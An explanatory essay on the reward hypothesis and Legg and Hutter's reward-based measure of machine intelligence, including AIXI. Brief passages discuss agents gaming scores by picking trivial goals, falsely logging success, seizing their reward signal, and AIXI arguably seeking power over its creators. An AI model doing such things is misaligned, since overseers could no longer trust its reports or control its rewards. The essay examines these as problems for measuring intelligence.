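# The reward hypothesis and the measurement of intelligence by externally supplied rewards

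## Agents, goals and rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that whatever a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve can be described as trying to collect as much as possible of a single number, called the reward, over time. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn what to do by trial and error. The learner is not told which actions are right, so it has to discover which ones bring reward, some of which do so only much later.

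In a related proposal, a tester decides what to reward, and a system has to discover what that is and then earn the reward. The total reward it earns might measure its intelligence. This proposal and the reward hypothesis rest on the same simple model of an agent in a world.

### The loop

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. The environment sends the agent a signal, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) split each signal into an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the agent's current situation is. In one of their illustrations, the possible signals are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), where the word is the observation and the number is the reward.

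Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the agent needs some way to know its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but most machines of the time lacked the necessary command of language, as do dogs and cats. A separate reward channel is a compromise. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it is always to get reward, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the tester can choose what to reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, as animal trainers do with food.

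The history is the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter put no limit on what carries out the policy. It could be a learning program or a human pressing keys.

Their Two Coins Game illustrates these parts. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads before the coins settle. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

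With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. So a player who always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average, and a player who always guesses two earns 25 cents. Suppose someone bends the coins, without telling the players, so that each lands heads with probability p. Two heads then come up with probability p² and one head with probability 2p(1 − p), so two is the better guess when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.8, guessing two wins 64% of rounds and guessing one wins 32%. An agent that counts the heads can notice the change and switch its guess, while an agent with a fixed guess of one keeps losing about two rounds in three.

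### Return, discounting and value

The goal of maximising reward is incomplete without a period over which to count it. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

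The return is the sum of rewards over time. A plain sum works if the interaction has a definite end, but it may be infinite if the interaction can go on forever. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and little more than 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 in this case. Only the immediate reward matters at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 an agent that is sure to reach its goal eventually has no reason to hurry. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

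Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, we average the return over everything that could happen. This average is the value of the policy in that environment. Legg and Hutter write it as

V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, E takes the average, and Γ is the sum of all the weights γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps the value between 0 and 1.

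Under geometric discounting, the quick agent has a value of about 0.90 whatever the discount factor. The explorer has a value of about 0.21 at γ = 0.95 and about 0.94 at γ = 0.999, and it overtakes the quick one at roughly γ = 0.998. So which agent does better depends on how much weight we choose to give future rewards. Legg and Hutter concede this, and in their view geometric discounting has only turned the choice into a parameter, which is awkward for anyone who wants a single measure of intelligence.

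### Reward and utility

Decision theorists usually describe goals differently, with a utility function that assigns a number to a whole outcome, which here means a whole history. The agent need not receive this number and may not be able to work it out.

A friend watching the Two Coins Game might care only that the player ends the evening with more wins than losses. Her utility function assigns 1 to every history in which this happens and 0 to all others. The game pays a dollar for each correct guess, so when the player is already far ahead, another win still earns a dollar but adds nothing to the friend's utility.

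Can we turn her utility into a reward? Yes, in a sense. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that one can always pay, at each step, the change in utility which that step brings:

reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

For the friend, this gives a reward of 1 in the round that puts the player ahead, −1 in a round that cancels the lead, and 0 in every other round. The rewards add up to her utility for the evening. But whoever assigns them has to remember the score, because the latest toss alone does not determine the reward. For an arbitrary utility function, they may have to remember the entire history, which is more than a limited agent or observer can manage. A Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, is much more restrictive, and whether a goal can be expressed in that form depends on a set of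 axioms about preferences.

Goals also differ in who holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if an outsider, such as the agent's designer, supplies it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers a third case, in which the agent never perceives its reward and can only estimate it by running an experiment, which may require substantial resources.

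### The hypothesis and its history

Sutton claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

"Expected value" and "cumulative sum" are the average and the return described above. "Scalar" means one number, so an agent with several aims must combine them into one total. "Received" means that the number reaches the agent, which distinguishes the hypothesis from a utility function over histories. The least precise phrase is "well thought of". Bowling and colleagues make it precise by requiring that, for any goal, some reward and some discounting rule rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

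The reward hypothesis does not mention pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports on a 2023 public discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas treated pleasure and pain as biological signals that often accompany reward but do not always match it. An athlete in training, for instance, endures pain for a later achievement. Sutton and Haas did not agree on exactly how reward and pleasure are related.

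The sentence first appeared on Sutton's web page. The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) credit it to that page and to a 2017 online lecture by Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, and Bowling and colleagues name Sutton and Littman jointly in their conference slides. The sentence also appears in the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose 2018 edition is now a usual citation for it. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the relevant section of the book, gives the example of chess, where the agent receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It receives nothing for capturing pieces, since an agent rewarded for captures may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The ambition behind the sentence is older. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote Sutton's 1992 description of reinforcement learning as, in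 a sense, "the whole AI problem in a microcosm".

Researchers have not agreed on whether the reward hypothesis is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), David Abel opened a journal club presentation of the paper by comparing "agency" today with "computation" before Alan Turing, a word that everyone uses and nobody has defined precisely. Murphy cautiously says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". That seems right, and it is why much of the later work consists of attempts to define a goal.

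### From goals to intelligence

The hypothesis concerns only goals, so connecting it to intelligence requires a definition of intelligence. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use the one from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people get what they want.

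Bowling and colleagues combine McCarthy's definition of intelligence with Sutton's hypothesis. If Sutton is right, every goal has a reward signal such that achieving the goal is the same as maximising the reward. If McCarthy is right, intelligence is the computing that goes into achieving goals. A program that maximised expected cumulative reward for any signal in any environment would solve reinforcement learning. It would also do the computing for every goal, which by McCarthy's definition is all of intelligence, so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues add, more tentatively, that it might also be necessary, since a system that could achieve every goal would at least implicitly be maximising reward.

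This argument is neat, but it shows less than it may seem to. It depends heavily on what "solve" means. And a suitable reward could exist for every goal without anyone knowing what that reward is, or how a machine with limited time could learn from it.

McCarthy's premise is also less certain than it looks. In the same article he asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence, and answers "Not yet", because we cannot yet say in general which kinds of computation to call intelligent. Sutton raised a different worry in a 2016 post, which Andy Matuschak's notes summarise under the title *Rich Sutton*. He asked how we know that something has a goal, and whether a thermostat has one. His answer, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. On that view,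 whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer.

### Three claims about reward

The argument from Sutton and McCarthy is one reason people conflate three separate claims. The expression claim is the reward hypothesis itself, that we can express every goal as a reward. The production claim is that pursuing reward gives rise to intelligence. David Silver and colleagues defend it in *Reward is enough* (2021), where they suggest that maximising reward is enough to drive most if not all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. The measurement claim, which comes mainly from Legg and Hutter, is that the reward an agent earns is a good measure of its intelligence.

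In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, the reward expresses the goal perfectly, yet the best possible policy is a one-line program that always guesses one. Maximizing this reward neither produces nor demonstrates intelligence. A person could therefore accept the expression claim in full and still doubt that maximizing reward produces intelligence or that reward measures it. Defenders will reply that the game is too simple, and that they had in mind a rich environment (for production) or a wide range of environments (for measurement). These are extra conditions that are not part of the expression claim. Even a rich environment may not be enough. Murphy describes tasks with sparse reward, where the reward function is correct but zero almost everywhere, so an agent may hardly ever encounter anything to learn from.

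One can just as easily reject the expression claim and keep the rest. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable, so that a person may have no preference between them, which is different from being indifferent. If some goals are like that, no single number captures them. But an animal that spends its life looking for food in a complicated world might still develop memory, perception and foresight, which is all the production claim requires. A tester can also do without the expression claim if enough goals can be expressed as rewards to make a decent test. Legg and Hutter say only that seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test fits their framework, a weaker claim than Sutton's.

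A reward can measure an agent's intelligence even if it played no part in producing the agent. Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't specify how the agent works, so a tester can use a reward to score a chess program that engineers wrote by hand.

Even if the pursuit of rewards produces intelligence, the rewards an agent earns do not necessarily measure it. The pursuit of food may have shaped the intelligence of dogs, but a well-fed dog may still ignore the treats in a test and earn almost nothing. The tester would then learn more about its appetite than about its abilities. Even with a hungry dog, the score mixes the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to do it, a difficulty that Legg and Hutter take from research on animals.

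## The problem with scoring an agent on a goal it chooses itself

If a well-fed dog scores nothing in a test because it does not want the treats, we could find out what it does want and score it on that instead. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, takes this approach with people. He defines "successful intelligence" as your skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your sociocultural context. Some people want good grades, and others want to become a basketball player, an actress or a musician, so it would be unfair to score the musician on basketball.

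If we let an agent choose its own goal and count only how often it succeeds, a perfect score may require no intelligence. The agent can choose a goal that it will meet whatever it does. Someone can name the goal afterwards to fit whatever the agent did. Or the agent can control the score, so that the score no longer depends on the goal. People mostly want things that are hard to get, but a machine doesn't have to, and neither does a person who knows how the scoring works.

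### Two agents and a lock

Suppose a lock has a four-digit code, and after each try a display shows how many leading digits are right. If the code is 2105 and someone enters 2000, the display shows 1, because the first digit is right and the second is wrong.

Agent B starts at 0000 and at each try raises the first wrong digit by one. For the code 2105, it enters 0000, 1000, 2000, 2100 and then 2101 through 2105, which makes nine tries. B always needs one more try than the sum of the code's digits. It sets itself the goal of opening the lock within ten tries, so it succeeds when the digits add up to nine or less. Of the 10,000 possible codes, C(13, 4) = 715 meet this condition, which gives B a success rate of 7.15%.

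Agent A ignores the display. It sets itself the goal of pressing a key, presses one, and succeeds every time.

If both agents have the same goal, opening the lock within 37 tries, B always succeeds because four digits add up to at most 36. A enters 37 different codes at random, so it succeeds 0.37% of the time.

| Agent | Goal it chose | Success at that goal | Success at opening the lock within 37 tries |
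|---|---|---|---|
| A | Press a key | 100% | 0.37% |
| B | Open the lock within ten tries | 7.15% | 100% |

A named its goal in advance and achieved it, so it has not cheated. But pressing any key would have achieved that goal, so we can learn nothing from A's success about how it chooses which key to press.

Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that an agent choosing its own goals to maximise expected reward would repeatedly select the nearest achievable one. We should therefore expect a clever agent to choose an easy goal, as A did, if its only aim is a high score. If B also decided to press a key, both agents would score 100%, and the score would no longer show which one can open locks.

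### Naming the goal afterwards

Suppose A never declared a goal. An observer watches it enter 7301, then 0448, then 9120, and says its goal was to enter those codes in that order. By that standard, A has succeeded perfectly. The observer can provably do the same for any agent.

Let π be any deterministic policy, meaning a rule that gives exactly one action for each history. Define a utility function U over histories as follows:

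U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives for the history up to that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π takes the prescribed action at every step, so its history has a utility of 1 however the environment responds. Its expected utility is therefore 1. No policy can do better, because U never exceeds 1, so π is optimal for U in every environment.

Any policy that has some chance of departing from π has an expected utility below 1, so π is the single best policy under U. The same construction works for a policy that chooses its actions at random. The utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the policy had some chance of choosing each action taken, and 0 to the rest. The policy then also gets the maximum score, although other policies may equal it.

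The proof holds whatever π does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its utility function is 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation and 0 otherwise, so it maximises utility perfectly. A and B do too, each with its own function. Every agent gets a perfect score this way, so the scores can't be used to rank agents.

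U is a goal by the broad definition that Bowling and colleagues use, which counts any preference between histories. In ordinary speech we expect more of a goal. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays optimally, but the table loses to almost anybody. We can predict how the searching program will play under the new rules by assuming that it is trying to win, and on this view we ascribe goals in order to make such predictions. "Following this table" is a complicated and peculiar goal that perhaps should not count. But the essay acknowledges that it has no theory of which goals do count. Some measures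 are meant to supply one by penalising contrived goals, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) computes the probability that behaviour comes from the pursuit of some goal.

The proof also limits what we can conclude about the reward hypothesis from behaviour. Whatever an agent does, some utility function fits its behaviour, so finding one is no evidence that the agent had a goal, let alone that it was good at achieving it.

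One remedy is to require the goal to be stated before the agent acts. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *if it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, one commenter asks whether all possible behaviour maximises some function. Another agrees and replies that this is why someone must specify the function beforehand. This requirement prevents an observer from fitting a goal in hindsight, but an agent that knows its own program, such as A, can still announce the list of codes it is about to enter and then enter them.

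### Controlling the score

An agent can also make its score meaningless while keeping a demanding goal. Suppose B records its own results and writes "opened" after every session. Its official success rate rises from 7.15% to 100%, although it opens no more locks than before.

Gershman asks what would prevent an agent that assigns its own rewards from entering "perpetual bliss", in which it finds every state infinitely rewarding. His answer for living things is natural selection, since animals that enjoy falling off cliffs die early. Someone testing an agent can't rely on natural selection to prevent this. Legg and Hutter (2006) concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time. An agent may also take over a reward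 signal that someone else was supposed to control.

### Why a test needs a goal, and more than one

We can't avoid the problem by leaving goals out, because a test of intelligence needs an objective that the agent actively pursues. Legg and Hutter consider an agent that has no objective, and another that has no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. They allow that either might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence".

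This does not yet show that the objective must come from outside, because we can watch B pursue the goal it set itself. Legg and Hutter give a further reason, which is that an agent with a built-in goal has only one. Suppose an engineer builds a machine to open a single lock and stores the combination, 2105, in its memory. The machine opens that lock on the first try, well before B does, but is useless on any other. If we can test an agent on only one goal, we cannot tell how much of the work its engineer did in advance.

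A designer can also give an agent different goals without a reward channel. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises its expected total reward, to a class of agents that have their ultimate goals as a parameter and need no reward signal. The motivation is safety, since AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. These agents also aren't limited to one goal, because a designer can change the parameter. But to compare two of them, someone still has to choose the same parameter value for both.

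The goal used to score an agent doesn't have to be inside the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the utility function is external to both the agent and its environment, and defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents may represent this function, but they don't have to. The owner of the lock can score A on opening it within 37 tries even if A doesn't know that anyone wants it open.

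### A test-taker with other purposes

That may be useful to the owner, but it may be unfair to A. Suppose A is a bored teenager who understood the display at once but just likes the click of the keys. His score of 0.37% on the common goal is an accurate measure of how often he opens the lock, but a very misleading measure of whether he could.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes this objection about organisms in general. An organism acts for its own purposes, chiefly its own well-being or that of its kind. A test is like a game someone else designed. The tester presumes that the object is to win, but the organism may be using the game to serve its own goals. Legg and Hutter acknowledge part of the problem when they discuss animals. Because humans devise the tests, they are always at risk of being biased towards our own senses, movements and motives. Rats,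 for instance, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses.

In an experiment by Chu and Schulz that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. When the experimenter told them to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. Children invited to play did so less often. A tester who scored all the children on saving effort might wrongly conclude that the playing children could not see which pencils were closer, when in fact they were no longer trying to save effort.

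The objection applies more strongly to low scores than to high ones. An agent that guesses at random opens the lock within 37 tries 0.37% of the time, so it would open two in a row this way about once in 73,000 attempts. If B manages it twice, we can be fairly confident that B can use the display, whatever its reasons. A's failure may come from inability, indifference or a private purpose, and we can't tell which from the key presses alone. The tester can offer A something better for opening the lock. If A then opens it, the earlier failure was not due to inability, but if A still fails, the offer may not have been good enough. So a test with an external goal can show that an agent has an ability, but it can show that the agent lacks one only if we assume the agent was trying.

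Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reaches much the same dilemma while trying to compare people with AI systems. Internal rewards may explain an agent's behavior but are hard to test, while external rewards are testable only if we assume that all the subjects pursue them.

Bruiger's own standard does not solve this problem. He holds that biological intelligence is the ability to survive, which organisms do at least pursue. But he also says that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent", and that every living species is by definition smart enough for its current niche. Every species therefore passes, just as every policy is optimal for some utility function. We could rank species by counting offspring, but Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth. Bruiger is right that a low score may reflect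 other purposes, but it doesn't follow that we can measure intelligence by scoring each agent on its own purposes.

### Weighting chosen goals by difficulty

A natural compromise is to let agents choose their goals but give more credit for harder ones, as in diving. Agent A would then get no credit for pressing a key.

To test this compromise, we can measure a goal's difficulty by how often a random guesser achieves it. If the guesser succeeds with probability p, the goal is worth log₂(1/p) points. The guesser always presses a key, so A's goal is worth 0 points. The guesser opens the lock within ten tries with probability 0.001, so B's goal is worth about 10 points, but B scores only 0.7 on average because it succeeds 7.15% of the time. If B chose the 37-try goal instead, it would score about 8 points every time. So far the compromise works well, since B scores higher than A with either goal.

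But a goal that a random guesser would almost never achieve may still be trivial for the agent that chose it. Suppose A memorises ten arbitrary codes and makes entering them in that order its new goal. The random guesser has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of doing the same, so the goal is worth roughly 133 points, and A achieves it every time by reciting the list.

We could replace the random guesser with a baseline that can follow instructions. Reciting a list would then score zero. But if the baseline can also read the display and use it as B does, opening the lock within 37 tries scores zero too, and the score for opening it within ten tries falls from about 10 points to 3.8. The 37-try goal scored higher than the ten-try goal against the random guesser, so changing the baseline reverses their ranking. Neither A nor B can settle which baseline is right, so whoever chooses it reintroduces an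 external standard.

A goal's difficulty could perhaps be measured by how few test-takers achieve it, much as modern IQ scores compare a person with a larger group. Legg and Hutter think this would be a problem for machines, because some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the distribution keeps changing as technology advances. B's score could fall just because someone manufactured a thousand better lock-openers.

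Gershman proposes a way for the agent to measure difficulty itself, although he intends it for choosing goals and not for measuring intelligence. In his formula, the appeal of a goal is its true value to the agent minus the agent's own estimate of that value, so an agent should prefer goals on which it can do better than it currently predicts. This steers the agent away from goals that are too easy or too hard, and a goal loses its appeal once the agent has mastered it. As a score, however, the formula would be perverse, because an agent that underestimated itself would outscore both A and B. B knows that it can always open the lock within 37 tries, so the goal's true value equals B's estimate and B scores 0. A also scores 0 for pressing a key.

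If every way of weighting chosen goals needs an outside standard, the tester might as well choose the goals too. But the tester still needs weights. Suppose the display breaks and always shows 0. B enters 0000, 1000 and so on up to 9000 and then has nothing left to try, so it opens the lock for only 0.1% of codes. A ignores the display and still opens the lock for 0.37% of codes in 37 tries. B is far better than A when the display works but slightly worse when it is broken, so their overall ranking depends on how much each kind of lock counts.

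Legg and Hutter call the weighting of performance in different areas a fundamental problem for human tests, and they face it again in their own measure. They give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Without it, a tester who wants a single number still has to decide how much weight to give a lock with a broken display.

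## A measure that supplies the goal as a reward signal

Legg and Hutter score an agent by summing its performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. In each environment, a reward signal supplies the goal.

### Why a reward and not an instruction

Legg and Hutter choose a reward signal after ruling out two other ways to give an agent a goal. A built-in goal is too narrow, and explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language. A reward signal requires only an agent that tries to increase its reward.

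A tester could also demonstrate a task and let the agent copy it. But copying requires additional abilities, so a reward is still the least demanding option.

The drawback is that the agent starts without knowing what the reward is for. Suppose a new agent faces the four-digit lock and gets a reward of 1 whenever the lock opens. It has to learn how the lock works, including what the display means, and that opening the lock earns the reward. If it enters codes at random, it will need 10,000 tries on average to get its first reward. Agent B knew all this from the start because its designer did. The tester could help by giving a reward of 0.1 for each correct leading digit, but would then be doing part of the agent's learning for it.

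Learning also takes time that the agent could have used for collecting reward. The explorer from the first section falls 56 behind the quick agent in its first 80 rounds. The action it finds by exploring yields 0.1 more per round, so it needs another 560 rounds to catch up.

The explorer could not have known beforehand that a better action existed. If there had been none, it would have gone back to earning 0.9 and stayed 56 behind. In a game of 1,000 rounds, exploring increases the expected total reward only if the chance of finding the better action is above 61%, but in a game of 10,000 rounds, a chance of 6% is enough. So the right amount of exploration depends on how long the game lasts and on what the agent expects the world to contain before it has seen much of it.

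Legg and Hutter think that speed of learning is central to intelligence. An agent may solve a hard problem immediately just because it has experience, or eventually just because it has tried everything. Their 2006 report compares two agents to show how little performance in the very long run can reveal. One acts at random throughout. The other takes the wrong action for 100 rounds, the right one until round 5,000, and random ones after that. The first does better in the short term and the second in the medium term, but they are equally successful in the limit.

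### The formula, term by term

To get a score, we need a rule for weighing early rewards against late ones. No single discount factor suits every task, because a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter consider weighting round k by 1/k² instead, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age. This rule removes the parameter but still favours early rewards. It gives the quick agent a value of 0.90 and the explorer only 0.21, because the first 80 rounds carry more than 99% of the weight.

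Their solution is to move the choice into the environments. They admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and then simply add up the rewards:

V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

One such environment might last 100 rounds and give rewards a hundredth the size of the original ones. The quick agent then has a value of 0.90 and the explorer 0.36. Another might last 1,000 rounds and give rewards a thousandth the size of the original ones, in which case the quick agent still has a value of 0.90 but the explorer has 0.936. The sum includes both environments, so nobody has to choose which time scale is correct.

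The next term is the set of environments, which Legg and Hutter call E. They want it to be as large as possible because they regard flexibility as a defining characteristic of intelligence. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But E can't contain every conceivable environment, since some have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. So Legg and Hutter require the probabilities that govern an environment to be computable. Random environments still qualify, because a short program can state that each side of a coin has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict a series of tosses.

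There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they argue that ordinary intelligence tests already favor simplicity. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58, but we prefer 10 because its rule is simpler.

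To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. The complete formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

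Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in E, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π earns in μ. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 13 bits. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. A specialist that earns a reward of 1 in the more complex environment and 0 in the simpler one scores about 0.00012. A generalist that earns 0.3 in each scores about 0.00033, nearly three times as much.

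Agent B beats agent A by 100% to 0.37% when the display works, and A beats B by 0.37% to 0.1% when it always shows 0. By the same arithmetic, A comes out ahead on these two locks alone if the broken lock has more than about 370 times the weight of the working one. It has that much weight if its program is just nine bits shorter, which is little more than one character of ordinary program text. A display that always shows 0 could easily shorten the program by that much. B would presumably recover its lead over the whole of E if it could learn anything else, but the example shows how steeply the weighting favors short programs.

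A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with a rich and intricate structure in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. They still weight environments by complexity because they want agents that prefer simple explanations to earn more reward on average. They accept that this preference sometimes leads to disaster. In one example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each "Yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", and the questioner then shoots him. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said "No" and survived. The formula averages over environments and gives games with a hidden gun less weight than games without one, because they take longer to describe.

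### From random actions to planning

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it orders some simple agents sensibly. They rank an agent that acts at random lowest. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails in almost all the others. They rank a simple learner above both. It keeps a table of the average reward following each action after each observation, and it takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. An agent whose table covers its last two actions, observations and rewards ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still.

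Two small games show what memory and planning add. In the alternating game, the agent chooses up or down and sees only its reward. An action in round k earns 2^(−k) if it differs from the previous action, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 in round 2, 1/8 in round 3 and so on, for a total of 1/2. An agent that chooses at random averages half that. The agent with the two-step memory can learn to alternate, but the simple learner can't, because its table has one entry per action and no record of what it did last.

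The other game is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest and earn 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does and earns 2^(−k), where k is the number of that next round. In round 1, resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns 0, so an agent that considers only its next reward rests. Over two rounds, resting twice earns 3/64 while climbing and sliding earns 1/4, so an agent that plans two rounds ahead climbs. Always resting earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

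The slide also gives a reason to doubt the ranking. An agent that acts at random earns 0.225 there on average, while a short-sighted learner that has settled on resting, apart from its occasional random actions, earns only about 0.08. The worst agent on the list therefore beats two agents ranked above it in one of Legg and Hutter's own examples, a simple environment that has a lot of weight in the measure. Legg and Hutter say only that the simple learner beats random choice in almost all environments, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

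A bigger memory isn't always an advantage either. The larger table has more entries to fill, so an agent using it learns more slowly when a small one would have been enough, and slow learning can lose much of the reward. In the alternating game, an agent that works out the rule only after ten rounds has 1/512 of the total reward left to earn. Because the total reward is bounded, the reward per round must eventually shrink, but it can shrink much more slowly than this. If the reward in round k were 1/(k(k+1)), about 9% of the total would remain after ten rounds.

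It is unclear where people would rank. Legg and Hutter suggest that our universal intelligence may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, ranks at the top. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one a probability that falls with its complexity, as in the formula for Υ. After every observation and reward, it discards or downgrades the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then considers possible sequences of future actions and responses, averages over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

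*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains how this determines when AIXI explores. An action that may reveal something useful has a higher expected reward for that reason, so AIXI needs no separate instruction to be curious. It explores when the information is likely to bring more reward than exploring gives up, and stops when it is sufficiently certain. In the game of 1,000 rounds, it would explore if its hypotheses gave the better action a chance above 61%.

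By definition, no agent scores higher than AIXI under the same reference machine. AIXI is best on average, using the weights in the formula, but another agent can do better in a particular environment, as the dim player does in the game with the gun. Whether AIXI counts as the ideal agent therefore depends on those weights.

### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, as the length of a text depends on the language. If a translator program of c bits lets one machine imitate another, no object's complexity is more than c bits higher on the first machine than on the second. A few hundred bits hardly matter for very long strings, but in Υ even a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

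Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change which agent counts as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large without some restriction on the machine.

One of their constructions uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and split the remaining 0.001 among all the usual environments. The definition allows this because every environment still has some weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

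Leike and Hutter also keep the test fixed and change the machine inside AIXI. They give AIXI a "dogmatic prior", a near-certain belief that departing from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small threshold, so it never discovers that the belief is false. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. In general, a version of AIXI can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on an ordinary machine. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine that gives it a score as close as one likes to the maximum.

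Requiring short translators would not reliably exclude these contrived machines. On the machine behind the dogmatic prior, with the threshold at 0.001, a ten-bit translator is enough to imitate the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction must describe the favoured policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter add that any such requirement only raises the question of which machine to measure the translators on. They also report that Markus Müller tried to single out a natural machine by asking how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

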